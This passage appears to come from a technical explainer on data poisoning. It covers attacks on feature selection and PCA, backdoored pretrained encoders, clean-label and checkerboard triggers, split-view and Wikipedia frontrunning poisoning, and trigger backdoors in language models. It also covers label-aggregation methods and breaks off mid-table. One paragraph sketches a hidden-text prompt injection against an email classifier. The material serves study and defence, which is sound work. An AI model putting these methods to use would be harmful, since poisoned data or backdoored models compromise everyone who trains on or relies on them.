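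The data were 5,993 malicious PDFs from a collection called Contagio and 5,951 harmless ones from the web. Each feature was the count of one of 114 keywords that describe a PDF's internal structure. Xiao and colleagues capped the counts at 20 and divided them by 20, a fixed scaling that keeps a file with extremely high counts from dominating the training. They averaged results over five random splits, each with 300 training files and 5,000 test files. In one version of the attack, the attacker saw the training files, while in the other, the attacker had only 300 different files from the same source but still knew the features and the selection algorithm.

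The poisoned share ranged from 0% to 20% of the final training set, or up to 75 added files. Poisoning 20% of the set raised LASSO's test error from 2% to 20%. The elastic net and ridge regression did slightly better. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did far less damage. An attacker who had only substitute files did about as much damage as one who saw the real training set.

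To measure the effect on selection itself, Xiao and colleagues compared the top 30 features with and without poisoning, and likewise the top 50. They used Kuncheva's stability index,

I = (r × d − k²) / (k × (d − k)),

where d is the number of features available, k is the number in each selection, and r is the number that the two selections share. With 114 keywords, two random selections of 30 would share about eight, which gives an index near 0. Sharing 19 gives 0.50, and sharing all 30 gives 1.

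For LASSO and the elastic net, the index fell quickly towards zero. LASSO's feature selection was already close to random when poisoned files made up less than 5% of the training set (at most 15 files). Disrupting selection thus took far fewer poisoned files than raising the error to 20%.

An index near zero means that the attacker has disrupted feature selection, but Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the attacker could make the algorithm select a chosen set of features. Their conclusion that the attacker can "almost arbitrarily control feature selection" is therefore stronger than the experiment supports. The training sets were also small for 114 features, and the paper leaves open how the effect depends on the ratio of training examples to features.

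### Why sparsity helps the attacker

Ridge regression selected features most stably. It ordinarily doesn't set any weight to exactly zero, so users select features by ranking the weights and keeping the largest. The table below repeats the earlier calculation for all three methods, with λ = 0.25 and an even mix of penalties in the elastic net.

| Method | Penalises | Weight at correlation 0.30 | Weight at correlation 0.24 |
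|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | Absolute weights | 0.050 | 0 |
| Elastic net | Half absolute, half squared | 0.156 | 0.102 |
| Ridge | Squared weights | 0.240 | 0.192 |

The same poisoning reduces the feature's weight by a fifth under ridge regression and to zero under LASSO. A sparse method has a cut-off, and an attacker only needs to push a feature across it. A sparse model also relies on fewer features, so each change to the list matters more. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge regression held up better because it selected more features and spread its weights more evenly among them.

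This is consistent with LASSO's reputation for robustness, which concerns random variation. A model with few features is less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample. Poisoned examples don't average out as random errors do, because they all shift the model in a direction the attacker chose.

### Does the attacker need to see the data?

Deng and colleagues asked whether keeping the training set secret makes feature selection harder to corrupt. They considered two attackers, each trying to change which features LASSO selects by adding k records of limited size to the training set. Both know the selection algorithm and the probability distribution that generates the data. The data-aware attacker also sees the training set before choosing the records, while the data-oblivious attacker does not.

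Deng and colleagues prove that for any budget k and any two success rates, say 1% and 99%, there is a feature selection problem in which LASSO very probably finds the right features in clean data, no data-oblivious attacker succeeds more than 1% of the time, and a data-aware attacker succeeds at least 99% of the time.

The proof relies on the fact that, among a huge number of irrelevant features, a few will correlate with the label by chance in any sample, and one of them may lie just below LASSO's cut-off. The data-aware attacker finds that feature and pushes it over the cut-off. The data-oblivious attacker knows that such a feature probably exists, but every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be the one, and the limited size of each record prevents the attacker from pushing all of them hard enough at once.

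The theorem assumes that the features are independent and normally distributed, that the label is a weighted sum of a few of them plus noise, and that there are as many irrelevant features as the proof requires. It shows that a guarantee against one kind of attacker can fail completely against the other, but not that secrecy protects any given dataset.

In experiments, Deng and colleagues gave attackers between 0% and 100% of the training records. Each attacker chose a feature and added identical records with a 1 for that feature, 0 for all others and a label of 1, so only the choice of feature differed. On synthetic data with 300 records and 500,000 features, the data-oblivious attacker, who saw no records, needed far more poisoned records on average than the attacker who saw them all. The pattern was similar on two medical datasets, which had 171 and 187 patients and thousands of genes.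 Even with half the records, the attacker could not identify the most vulnerable gene. On images of handwritten digits, which are less noisy, a much smaller share of the records was enough to help the attacker.

That probably explains why substitute files worked so well against the PDF detector. With 114 keywords and classes that differ strongly, two samples from the same source will show much the same weaknesses. Secrecy should help most when a table has many more columns than rows. For example, hospitals that train a model jointly could use cryptographic methods that let each see only its own records.

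Deng and colleagues also prove that, in a two-dimensional classification example, a data-aware attacker who poisons a share ε of the training set can raise the error by an amount proportional to ε, while a data-oblivious attacker can raise it by at most an amount proportional to ε². Ignoring constants, poisoning 5% of the data can raise the error by 5% in the first case and by at most 0.25% in the second. However, the proof averages over all possible true boundaries between the classes, so the data-oblivious attacker also doesn't know the rule the model is supposed to learn. The gap therefore can't be attributed to the secrecy of the training set alone.

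### Tilting the principal components

A pipeline can also build new features out of old ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original columns with a smaller number of weighted sums, chosen to preserve as much of the data's variance as possible. It ignores labels, so an attacker can corrupt it without mislabelling anything. Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so an outlier 20 units away counts 400 times as much as a record 1 unit away.

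Suppose 1,000 records have two uncorrelated columns, both with mean 0 and with variances of 4 and 1. The first principal component lies along the first column. An attacker adds five records at (10, 20) and five at (−10, −20). The squares in each column now sum to 5,000 and the products of the two columns sum to 2,000, so the first component rotates to 45 degrees. If the pipeline keeps only this component, the ten added records change every other record's feature from the value in its first column to an equally weighted sum of both columns.

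In 2009, Rubinstein and colleagues demonstrated the danger on detectors of malicious network traffic, in work known as ANTIDOTE. These detectors treat the main components as normal traffic and raise an alarm when a record lies far from them. In the example above, a burst of traffic at (10, 10) is 10 units from the clean component but lies exactly on the tilted one. According to Zhang and colleagues, the remedy was a robust version of PCA that reduces the influence of poisoned records.

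### Tampered encoders

For image tasks, practitioners now often get their features by downloading a pretrained encoder, a neural network that turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding and gives similar inputs nearby embeddings. Its makers train it on a very large collection of inputs, often without labels. Users then train a classifier on the embeddings, or finetune the whole network by continuing to train it on their own labelled data.

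An attacker can plant a backdoor in an encoder by adding samples to its pretraining data or by altering its weights, as Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Platonic Defense*. Clean images get normal embeddings, but adding the trigger to any image moves its embedding into the cluster of a class the attacker chose. If the encoder places a triggered photo of a dog among the cats, a classifier that receives only the embedding will label it a cat. This exposes every classifier that uses the encoder without modifying it and has a class for that cluster, even if the classifier's own training examples and labels are clean.

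Finetuning can erase the backdoor, because it changes the encoder's weights. *Poison-then-Hide*, by Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), describes an attack designed to survive it. Their attacker collects a small dataset resembling the victim's and proceeds in three stages:

1. They finetune several copies of the encoder and search for a trigger that works on those copies but not on the original.
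2. They train the encoder on clean and triggered images together, so that it learns the victim's probable task along with the backdoor.
3. They train it further to suppress the response to the trigger, and then publish it.

The victim's finetuning on clean data restores the backdoor. In a test with ResNet-50, a common image network, and aerial photographs of 45 types of scene, the attack success rate was 0.01% before finetuning and 87% afterwards. Accuracy on clean images was 93%. Encoders that had learned the clean task better in the second stage tended to retain a stronger backdoor, presumably because finetuning then made smaller changes to the features that carried it.

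The attack also worked when the victim's images came from a different source, though less reliably. Jin and colleagues tested it on tissue slides from several hospitals, with "no tumor" as the target class. The conventional success rate for ResNet-50 was 92%, but this includes slides that show no tumour. The rate fell to 72% when they counted as successes only slides with a tumour that the trigger changed to "no tumor". For an older attack, the same correction reduced the rate from 57% to 2%.

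The attacker must guess the victim's task fairly closely. In one experiment, a poisoned encoder was prepared for photographs of house numbers, but the victim finetuned it on handwritten digits. The backdoor's success rate fell from 45% to 0.04%, although the labels were the same ten numerals. A poisoned encoder can pass its backdoor to many classifiers for one kind of task, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to do so for all of them.

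Most defences did badly against the ResNet-50 encoder. Neural Cleanse flagged one of five finetuned models and named the wrong classes. Fine-Pruning cut the attack's success rate to 20% but also cut accuracy from 93% to 62%. When Jin and colleagues retrained the network to recover the accuracy, the success rate rose to 48%. CLIP-Inspector did better, but it works only on CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions. It identified all five poisoned CLIP models and reduced the success rate to about 2%, with 95% accuracy on clean images.

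*BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes that some defences need the original pretraining data, which users of a downloaded encoder often lack. It instead disturbs an image more and more and tracks the embedding, which jumps abruptly if the disturbance disables a trigger. Chen and colleagues compare the suspect encoder with trusted ones. Large encoders trained independently tend to represent the same images as similar, so a small network can learn what a matching set of embeddings looks like and flag an image when the suspect encoder's embedding doesn't match the others. Chen and colleagues prove that a well-trained detector can separate matching embeddings from unrelated ones, and a triggered image should resemble the unrelated case. The method depends on the trusted encoders being clean.

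Language models can supply features too. An email provider might use one to judge whether each email demands urgent payment, and store the answer as 0 or 1. The sender writes part of the model's input, and could hide an instruction in white text that changes the answer. The provider can block this by giving the model only the text that the recipient would see, but an instruction in plain view would still reach the model.

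## Corrupted inputs that carry correct labels

Careful annotators can keep wrong labels out of a dataset, but they can't stop clean-label poisoning, because they judge an input by how it looks to a person, not by how it affects the model. Even if an annotator correctly labels a picture of a frog "frog", training on that picture may cause the model to mistake an aeroplane for a frog.

### Getting inputs into the training set

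An attacker can often supply inputs just by sending an email or uploading a file, but someone who leaves an image on a website can't be sure that a scraper will collect it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to make this much more likely.

Split-view poisoning targets datasets that are too large, or raise too many copyright problems, to distribute as files. The maintainers of LAION-400M, for example, published about 400 million links to images, each with a caption, and users download the images themselves. Some of the linked domains have since expired, and anyone who buys one can decide what later downloaders receive from it. In 2023, domains hosting 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, cost less than $60 a year.

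Carlini and colleagues tested whether people still downloaded these datasets by buying six expired domains for each of ten datasets, returning only error pages, and logging the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model assign a chosen image to the attacker's class 60% of the time. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none, since the one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was serving adverts.

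The attacker in this scenario can't edit the captions, so NIST would call the attack clean-label. If the new picture doesn't fit its old caption, though, the result is much the same as a label flip. A person who compared the two would notice, but nobody compares 400 million pairs by hand. On a smaller dataset that people do check, the attacker needs one of the subtler methods described below.

Frontrunning, the other route, targets datasets built from snapshots of a site that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever was on the page when the software copied it. In 2022, the snapshot software copied English articles in order of their ID numbers on the 1st and 20th of each month, at nearly the same pace each time, so an article it reached seven hours into one snapshot would come up about seven hours into the next.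 Carlini and colleagues could predict when the software would copy an article to within about an hour, and roughly 32% of reversions took longer than that.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The researchers made no edits to test this, and they expect rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that figure. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

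### Hash checks and new snapshots

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one byte of the file changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish the SHA-256 hash of every image so that downloaders can discard any image that no longer matches its hash. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, adopted the proposal, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check the hashes.

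A strict hash check also rejects harmless images, because websites resize and re-encode images for ordinary reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in the CC3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A strict check would throw away 62% of the available images. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Even a perfect check only guarantees that downloaders get what the maintainer saw, so it can't detect images that were already poisoned by then.

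For Wikipedia, the paper suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. The delay would catch about 90% of the bad edits that editors eventually undo. Wikimedia has since changed its exports, though not necessarily for this reason. *Publish Dumps 2*, an entry in Wikimedia's Phabricator project tracker, records a decision in January 2026 to publish snapshots only once a month and to add a new set of XML files from a new data pipeline. Wikimedia's download page now marks the old XML files as deprecated. The 6.5% estimate describes the old process, and it is unclear how precisely an attacker could time an edit under the new one.

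### Collisions in feature space

The last layer of an image network draws boundaries between the classes in feature space, where a photo's position is its embedding. Two photos can look quite different to a person and still have nearly the same embedding. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this to make a model misclassify one particular photo, the target t. They take a base image b from the class they want the model to predict, and search for a poison p that minimises

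‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²,

where f(p) is the embedding of p. The first term pulls the poison towards the target in feature space. The second keeps it looking like the base image, and β sets the balance.

Suppose t is a photo of a fish and b a photo of a dog. The annotator sees a dog and labels the poison "dog". To fit this label, training moves the boundary until the poison lies on the dog side, and the fish photo next to it usually ends up on that side too. Unlike a backdoor, the attack leaves the target photo untouched, so it can affect inputs that the attacker doesn't control. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email.

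In Shafahi and colleagues' first test, the victim trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, using 900 photos of dogs and 900 of fish. One poisoned photo was enough to make the network misclassify the target in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and accuracy on other photos barely changed. The setting favoured the attacker, because the last layer had 2,048 weights for 1,801 examples and could therefore fit every label, including the poison's. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate isn't possible in general.

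A single poison fails when the victim trains the whole network, because training adjusts the earlier layers until the poisoned dog has dog features again, while the fish's features stay the same. Shafahi and colleagues got around this by making 50 poisons from different base images and blending the target faintly into each, usually at 30% opacity. (Quiring and Rieck later used image scaling to hide the same kind of overlay.) On CIFAR-10, the attack made the model mistake a bird for a dog about 60% of the time. It worked better on unusual targets, succeeding on 70% of the 50 aeroplanes that the model had been least sure about, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones. The victim started from a trained network and made only ten more passes through the data, so the tests provide little evidence about training from scratch.

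The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) classes this attack and several successors as feature collision. Shafahi's attacker has to know the network's weights, but the attack in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) also works on networks the attacker has never seen. It surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, arrange the poisons with their centre close to the target. Crafting the poisons from several photos of the same object, taken from different angles, improved their attack on new photos of that object by over 16%. This makes the attack more practical, since an attacker will rarely know exactly which photo the model will see.

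### Backdoors under correct labels

Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) found in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoor hardly works when the adversary keeps every label correct by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. Even when a quarter of the target class (1,250 CIFAR-10 images) carried the trigger, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. A model can already classify a bird correctly from its beak and wings, so training does little to link the trigger to the label "bird".

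They solve this by weakening the natural cues. Before adding the trigger, the attacker uses a separate network to calculate a small change that makes the image as hard as possible to classify. A person still sees a bird, but the model can now learn the trigger more easily than the natural cues. Tsipras and colleagues limited the total change to a Euclidean distance of 300. If that is spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by about 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. With 75 such images, or 0.15% of the training set, the attack success rate passed 50% for half the classes.

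Measurements of the loss on the poisoned images during training supported the explanation. The loss was low with the trigger in place but stayed high throughout training when the trigger was removed, so the network had never learned to recognise those images by their natural content.

Weakening the cues with a moderate amount of random noise made the attack stronger, but heavy noise made it weaker. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that if almost nothing is left of the bird, the network learns a weak link that affects its prediction only when there is no other evidence. Such a link can't outweigh the clear features of an ordinary photo at test time.

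The original trigger was a small black-and-white square in one corner. It was easy to see, and it stopped working when the victim randomly cropped and flipped the training images, which is common. A faint version in all four corners still worked under these conditions, with 300 poisoned images. The attacker can also poison the training images with the faint trigger and then use a fully visible one on the trained model. In cases where the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the visible one almost always succeeded.

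### Checkerboard

Weakening images takes a trained network and a fair amount of computation. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Checkerboard* that an attacker needs neither. Their trigger makes alternate pixels slightly brighter and darker, in a chessboard pattern. On CIFAR-10, they changed each colour value by at most 10 out of 255.

They wanted a pattern that stands out as much as possible from the normal variation in photos, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. If gᵢ is the trigger's value at pixel i, between −1 and 1, their score for a pattern depends mainly on

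Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)²,

summed over all pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours. No pair can contribute more than (1 − (−1))² = 4. A checkerboard gets 4 from every pair, so no other pattern can beat it. The attacker can work this out without looking at a single training image.

Yang and colleagues added the pattern to 20 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 0.04%, and left the labels unchanged. The attack success rate averaged 95.72% on the image network ResNet-18, and accuracy on clean images didn't fall. Altering only one image gave a success rate of 74%. With the same 20 images and the same limit on pixel changes, none of seven older attacks exceeded about 10%. Tsipras and colleagues' method reached 0.57%, but it wasn't designed for so few altered images.

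Natural cues do compete with the trigger, as explained earlier, but this result shows that a sufficiently unusual trigger can work without any help. The exact pattern matters a great deal. Random noise of the same strength achieved 0.64%, and a checkerboard with squares two pixels wide achieved 34%.

The attack was weaker on transformers, a newer type of network. With 20 poisoned images, it succeeded 50% of the time on one transformer and 36% on another. On larger photos from 100 ImageNet classes, reaching an 84% success rate required altering 520 images, with pixel values changed by up to 16 out of 255. Those images were 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target class, a share few outsiders could supply.

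Blurring is the natural countermeasure because it averages neighbouring pixels. Strong blurring cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to almost zero, but the rate rose back to 51–71% when Yang and colleagues switched to the wider squares and poisoned 100 images. Blurring therefore makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. PoisonSpot, a detector designed for clean-label backdoors, found 5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 74% of the clean ones.

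### Getting chosen for labelling

If labelling is expensive, a poisoned input may never get a label. Many teams use active learning, in which the current model selects the items that people label next, usually those with the most uncertain predictions. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this selection.

Entropy is a common measure of uncertainty, defined as −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the model's probability for class k. With two classes, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99/1 prediction has 0.06. The attacker starts with high-entropy images from the target class and makes many variants of each by adding noise, blurring, or changing the brightness. They add the trigger to each variant, keep the one with the highest entropy, and repeat.

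Zhi and colleagues tested this on a pool of distorted CIFAR-10 images, of which the victim labelled 10%. The attacker poisoned 0.5% of the pool. Random selection picked about 9% of the poisoned images. Entropy-based selection picked 29% before optimisation and 89% after fifteen rounds of it, by which point poisoned images made up about 4.5% of the labelled data. The attack success rate was 16% under random selection, while under entropy-based selection optimisation raised it from 30% to 44%.

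The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to 94%, the best result across several datasets and budgets. The highest on CIFAR-10 at this budget was 48%. The attacker also needs the current model's weights. When Zhi and colleagues optimised the images on a different model, both selection and attack success fell to the level of random selection. The trigger was a wave pattern with an amplitude of 50, apparently on the same 0-to-255 scale as Checkerboard's 10. The experiments used the dataset's labels instead of having people label the images, so the claim that annotators wouldn't notice the pattern is untested.

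### Filling spam with ordinary words

Attacks on spam filters can be much cruder. In the dictionary attack that Nelson and colleagues described in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), each message contains a huge number of ordinary words. The earlier example, in which 30 correctly reported scams neutralised the word "invoice", is a small version of this attack.

Leaving out a smoothing step, SpamBayes scores each word as

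P = (s/S) / (s/S + h/H),

where s of the S spam messages and h of the H legitimate ones contain it. A score near 0 points to legitimate mail and a score near 1 to spam. Suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and the attacker adds 101 spam messages, 1% of the total, that each contain a whole dictionary. The word "meeting" appears in 400 legitimate messages and 20 spam messages, so its score rises from 0.05 to 0.23 and it still counts as a sign of legitimate mail. But "quorum" appears in only 10 legitimate messages and no spam, and its score jumps from 0 to 0.91.

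Rare words are the easiest to corrupt, and most legitimate messages contain several. Nelson and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless. They also tested a focused version, in which the attacker uses only words likely to appear in one particular message, such as a competitor's bid, so that the filter blocks that message.

A message that contains a whole dictionary is easy to recognise, and a provider could ignore everything after the first few hundred words of each message. The attacker could then split the dictionary across shorter messages, but would have to send more of them.

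### Files that must still run

A spammer can add almost any word to an email, but a malware author has less freedom because the program must still work. An attack calculated on a list of features may describe a file that nobody can build. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi and colleagues, 2020) sets four conditions for an attack: the attacker has a practical way to change the file, the changed file behaves as before, it looks plausible to a person, and the change survives preprocessing, such as the removal of unused code. Inserting code to obtain one feature usually adds others too.

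In their own experiments, they inserted code from harmless Android apps into malware to evade a detector that had already been trained. Poisoned files face the same constraints, as Severi and colleagues showed in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2021). Their attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and submits them to a threat feed that security companies use for training. Antivirus engines correctly label the programs harmless. Later the attacker puts the same trigger into malware. To choose the trigger, Severi and colleagues used methods that estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. They built a tool that sets the trigger's feature values in Windows programs without changing what the programs do, and used similar methods for PDFs and Android apps.

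In *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2023), Limin Yang and colleagues found that recent defences could still detect existing malware backdoors, partly because these backdoors protect any malware that carries the trigger, while attackers only need to protect their own. Their version responds only when the trigger appears together with patterns typical of the attacker's own malware. They built it from pieces of code found in harmless apps, and it escaped the defences they tried. The need to keep the file working makes an attack harder to build, but these results give little reason to rely on it as a defence.

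### Count or percentage

An attacker doesn't always seem to need more poison to corrupt a larger dataset. Checkerboard needed 20 images on CIFAR-10, and 20 also sufficed on a set of 162,770 photos of faces, though the two datasets differ in more than size. Most papers state budgets as percentages, which implies that the amount of poison needed grows with the dataset.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest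 models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training text.

In these experiments, the researchers poisoned pretraining text rather than labelled pairs. A language model learns from this text to predict the next word. The behaviour they planted was also very simple. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models on pairs of requests and responses, but the attacker wrote the responses too, so the poison was closer to dirty-label than to clean-label.

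Whether the number of poisoned examples or their percentage matters probably depends on whether clean data contradict them. A rare trigger appears almost nowhere else, so adding clean data does little to weaken what the model learned about it. The dictionary attack, by contrast, depends on the proportion of attack messages. If the provider had ten times as much mail with the same word frequencies, the 101 attack messages would raise the score of "quorum" only to 0.50, which is neutral. To raise it to 0.91 again, the attacker would need about ten times as many messages.

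## How people label data and how their answers are combined

Clean-label attacks work even if every annotator answers correctly. But annotators make honest mistakes, and dataset owners use label definitions, annotator training, repeated labelling and voting to keep those mistakes out. An attacker who wants to put wrong labels into a dataset has to get past the same measures.

### From definition to final label

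ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos, became the standard test of image recognition in the 2010s. One of its photos is labelled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, an American desert snake that looks nearly the same as the viper to a non-expert. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 photos in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. They confirmed the snake's identity with a reverse image search, which led to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

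Their seven annotators first practised on deliberately difficult classes, and the researchers reviewed the results before giving them real work. Each annotator then received a group of related classes, because few people can keep 1,000 classes in mind. Before labelling anything, they looked through the photos in each class, consulted references such as iNaturalist, and wrote a working definition. For a snake, the definition might include the shape of the head or the texture of the scales. The class names were unreliable, and the "tiger cat" class, for example, contained tabby cats, oncillas and actual tigers.

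Annotators drew a box around every object that stood out in each photo and chose its class, with suggestions from image-recognition models on the screen. They could use a "Not sure" button to set difficult objects aside for later. The researchers sometimes gave several annotators the same photos without telling them, and compared the answers. Annotators and researchers settled disputes in a group chat. In a second pass, the annotators reviewed photos they had already labelled.

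The second pass was necessary because the instructions kept changing. At first, annotators had to label every visible object, but the labels then depended on how far each annotator zoomed in. Some questions, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, came up only after labeling had begun.

### Experts and crowds

In-house labelling suits tasks that need training or expertise. A hospital that wants labels for chest X-rays might have two radiologists read each scan and a third decide when they disagree. The hospital knows who the radiologists are and can ask them to explain an answer. But their time is expensive, so each scan gets few readings.

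Crowdsourcing relies on many cheap answers instead. On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), clients post small tasks that workers complete for a small payment each, usually without either side learning the other's name. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) describes a project where MTurk workers went through ImageNet photos again, 480 candidate images per task. Amazon's 20% fee came to $4,060.80, which implies workers received about $20,300.

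ImageNet's original labels also came from MTurk, because a small team could not have checked more than a million photos. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain the procedure in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Software searched the web for the name of a class and its synonyms, in several languages. Workers saw the photos next to a definition of the class and marked the ones that showed an example of that class. For each class, at least ten workers voted on each photo in an initial sample, which the researchers used to estimate how confident they could be in a given set of votes. Workers then voted on each remaining photo until this confidence passed a threshold. Confirming that a photo showed a Burmese cat might take five votes, far more than confirming that it showed a cat of any kind.

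Whether a crowd can match experts depends on the task. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), which introduced a dataset of everyday scenes, compared MTurk workers with seven experts at listing the kinds of object in a picture. Eight workers together found more kinds than any single expert, although combining their answers also combines their false alarms. Extra workers help less if none of them knows the answer. Volkov and colleagues cite research on bird photos in which one expert label beat the average of ten crowd labels.

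### How often honest annotators are wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of ImageNet's test photos and found 5 errors, an accuracy of 99.7%. Later audits of the validation set found many more. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a model to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known datasets, and showed flagged examples to five MTurk workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it. By this measure, at least 5.8% of ImageNet's validation labels were wrong. Volkov and colleagues, who had people examine every photo, put the figure at about 12%, including the 3.8% of photos that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

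Part of the gap probably arises because people who see the snake next to the words "Saharan horned viper" have little reason to object, while people who have to choose among several desert snakes are more likely to think of a sidewinder.

Across the ten datasets, Northcutt and colleagues estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the model hadn't flagged. But some of the "errors" are closer to disagreements. Of the 725 labels counted as errors in IMDB's film reviews, the workers agreed on a different label for only 173 and reached no majority on the other 552.

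Individual crowd workers are far less accurate than these final labels. In the two MTurk datasets used in *Adversarial Learning from Crowds* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2022), the average worker was right 69% of the time when sorting scenes into eight classes and 73% when sorting songs into ten genres. A small number of workers supplied most of the labels, so one careless person could affect a large part of a dataset.

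Honest errors also cluster among the images that models tend to get wrong. ImageNet-Hard is a test set of such images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compares the labels of 5,464 of them with Volkov and colleagues' annotations and finds that 32% of the images have no correct label. A model marked wrong on one of these mislabeled images may well be right. Anyone who looks for poison among labels that differ from a model's predictions will also find many honest mistakes.

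### Measuring agreement

When nobody knows the right answers, dataset owners can at least check whether annotators agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people will often match by chance, especially if one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree. The term p_e is the share on which they would agree if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random.

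Suppose two people label 100 messages, and each marks 20 as spam. They agree on 15 spam messages and 75 legitimate ones, so p_o = 0.90. By chance, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of the messages. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. If each had marked half the messages as spam, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A high value doesn't prove that the labels are correct. Volkov and colleagues point out that if their shared table defines a class wrongly, the mistake spreads to every photo of that class, even if the annotators apply the definition consistently.

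Low agreement can come from the items or the workers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a test in which 165 crowd workers coded texts from published studies. The workers disagreed more on ambiguous texts, but they also agreed less with the human coders than those coders did with each other, on both easier and harder tasks. Ambiguity therefore can't fully explain the low agreement.

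### Majority voting

The simplest form of label aggregation is to choose the label with the most votes. Suppose five workers answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 ≈ 0.942.

The 10 is the number of ways exactly three of the five workers can be right, and the 5 is the number of ways exactly four can be right. Voting cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.8%.

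The benefit of majority voting shrinks quickly as workers become less accurate. If each worker is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. At 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single worker. Majority voting also gives a careful worker's answer the same weight as that of someone who clicks at random.

### The Dawid–Skene model

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the true labels and each worker's error rates together, although both are unknown at the start. As Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, the model describes each worker with a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the worker is to give each answer for each true label. A cautious worker who rarely reports spam might have this one:

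| Worker's answer | If the message is spam | If it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Spam" | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| "Legitimate" | 0.40 | 0.99 |

An answer of "spam" from this worker is strong evidence, because it is 60 times as likely for spam as for legitimate mail. An answer of "legitimate" is much weaker evidence, because it is only about 2.5 times as likely for legitimate mail as for spam. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

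The model assumes that workers' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. For example, if a message is spam, one worker mislabeling it doesn't make another worker more likely to mislabel it. The method can therefore multiply the probabilities of their answers.

If the confusion matrices were known, it would be easy to work out the probable labels, and if the labels were known, it would be easy to count each worker's mistakes. Expectation–maximisation alternates between the two:

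1. In the expectation step, the algorithm calculates how probable each label is for each item. It starts with how common the label is overall and multiplies this by the probability that each worker would give the answer they gave. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
2. In the maximisation step, it recalculates the confusion matrices and the frequency of each label. An item with a 0.8 probability of being spam counts as 0.8 of a spam message and 0.2 of a legitimate one.

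The algorithm repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing. Suppose four workers have labelled six messages:

| Message | A | B | C | D | Share of votes for spam |
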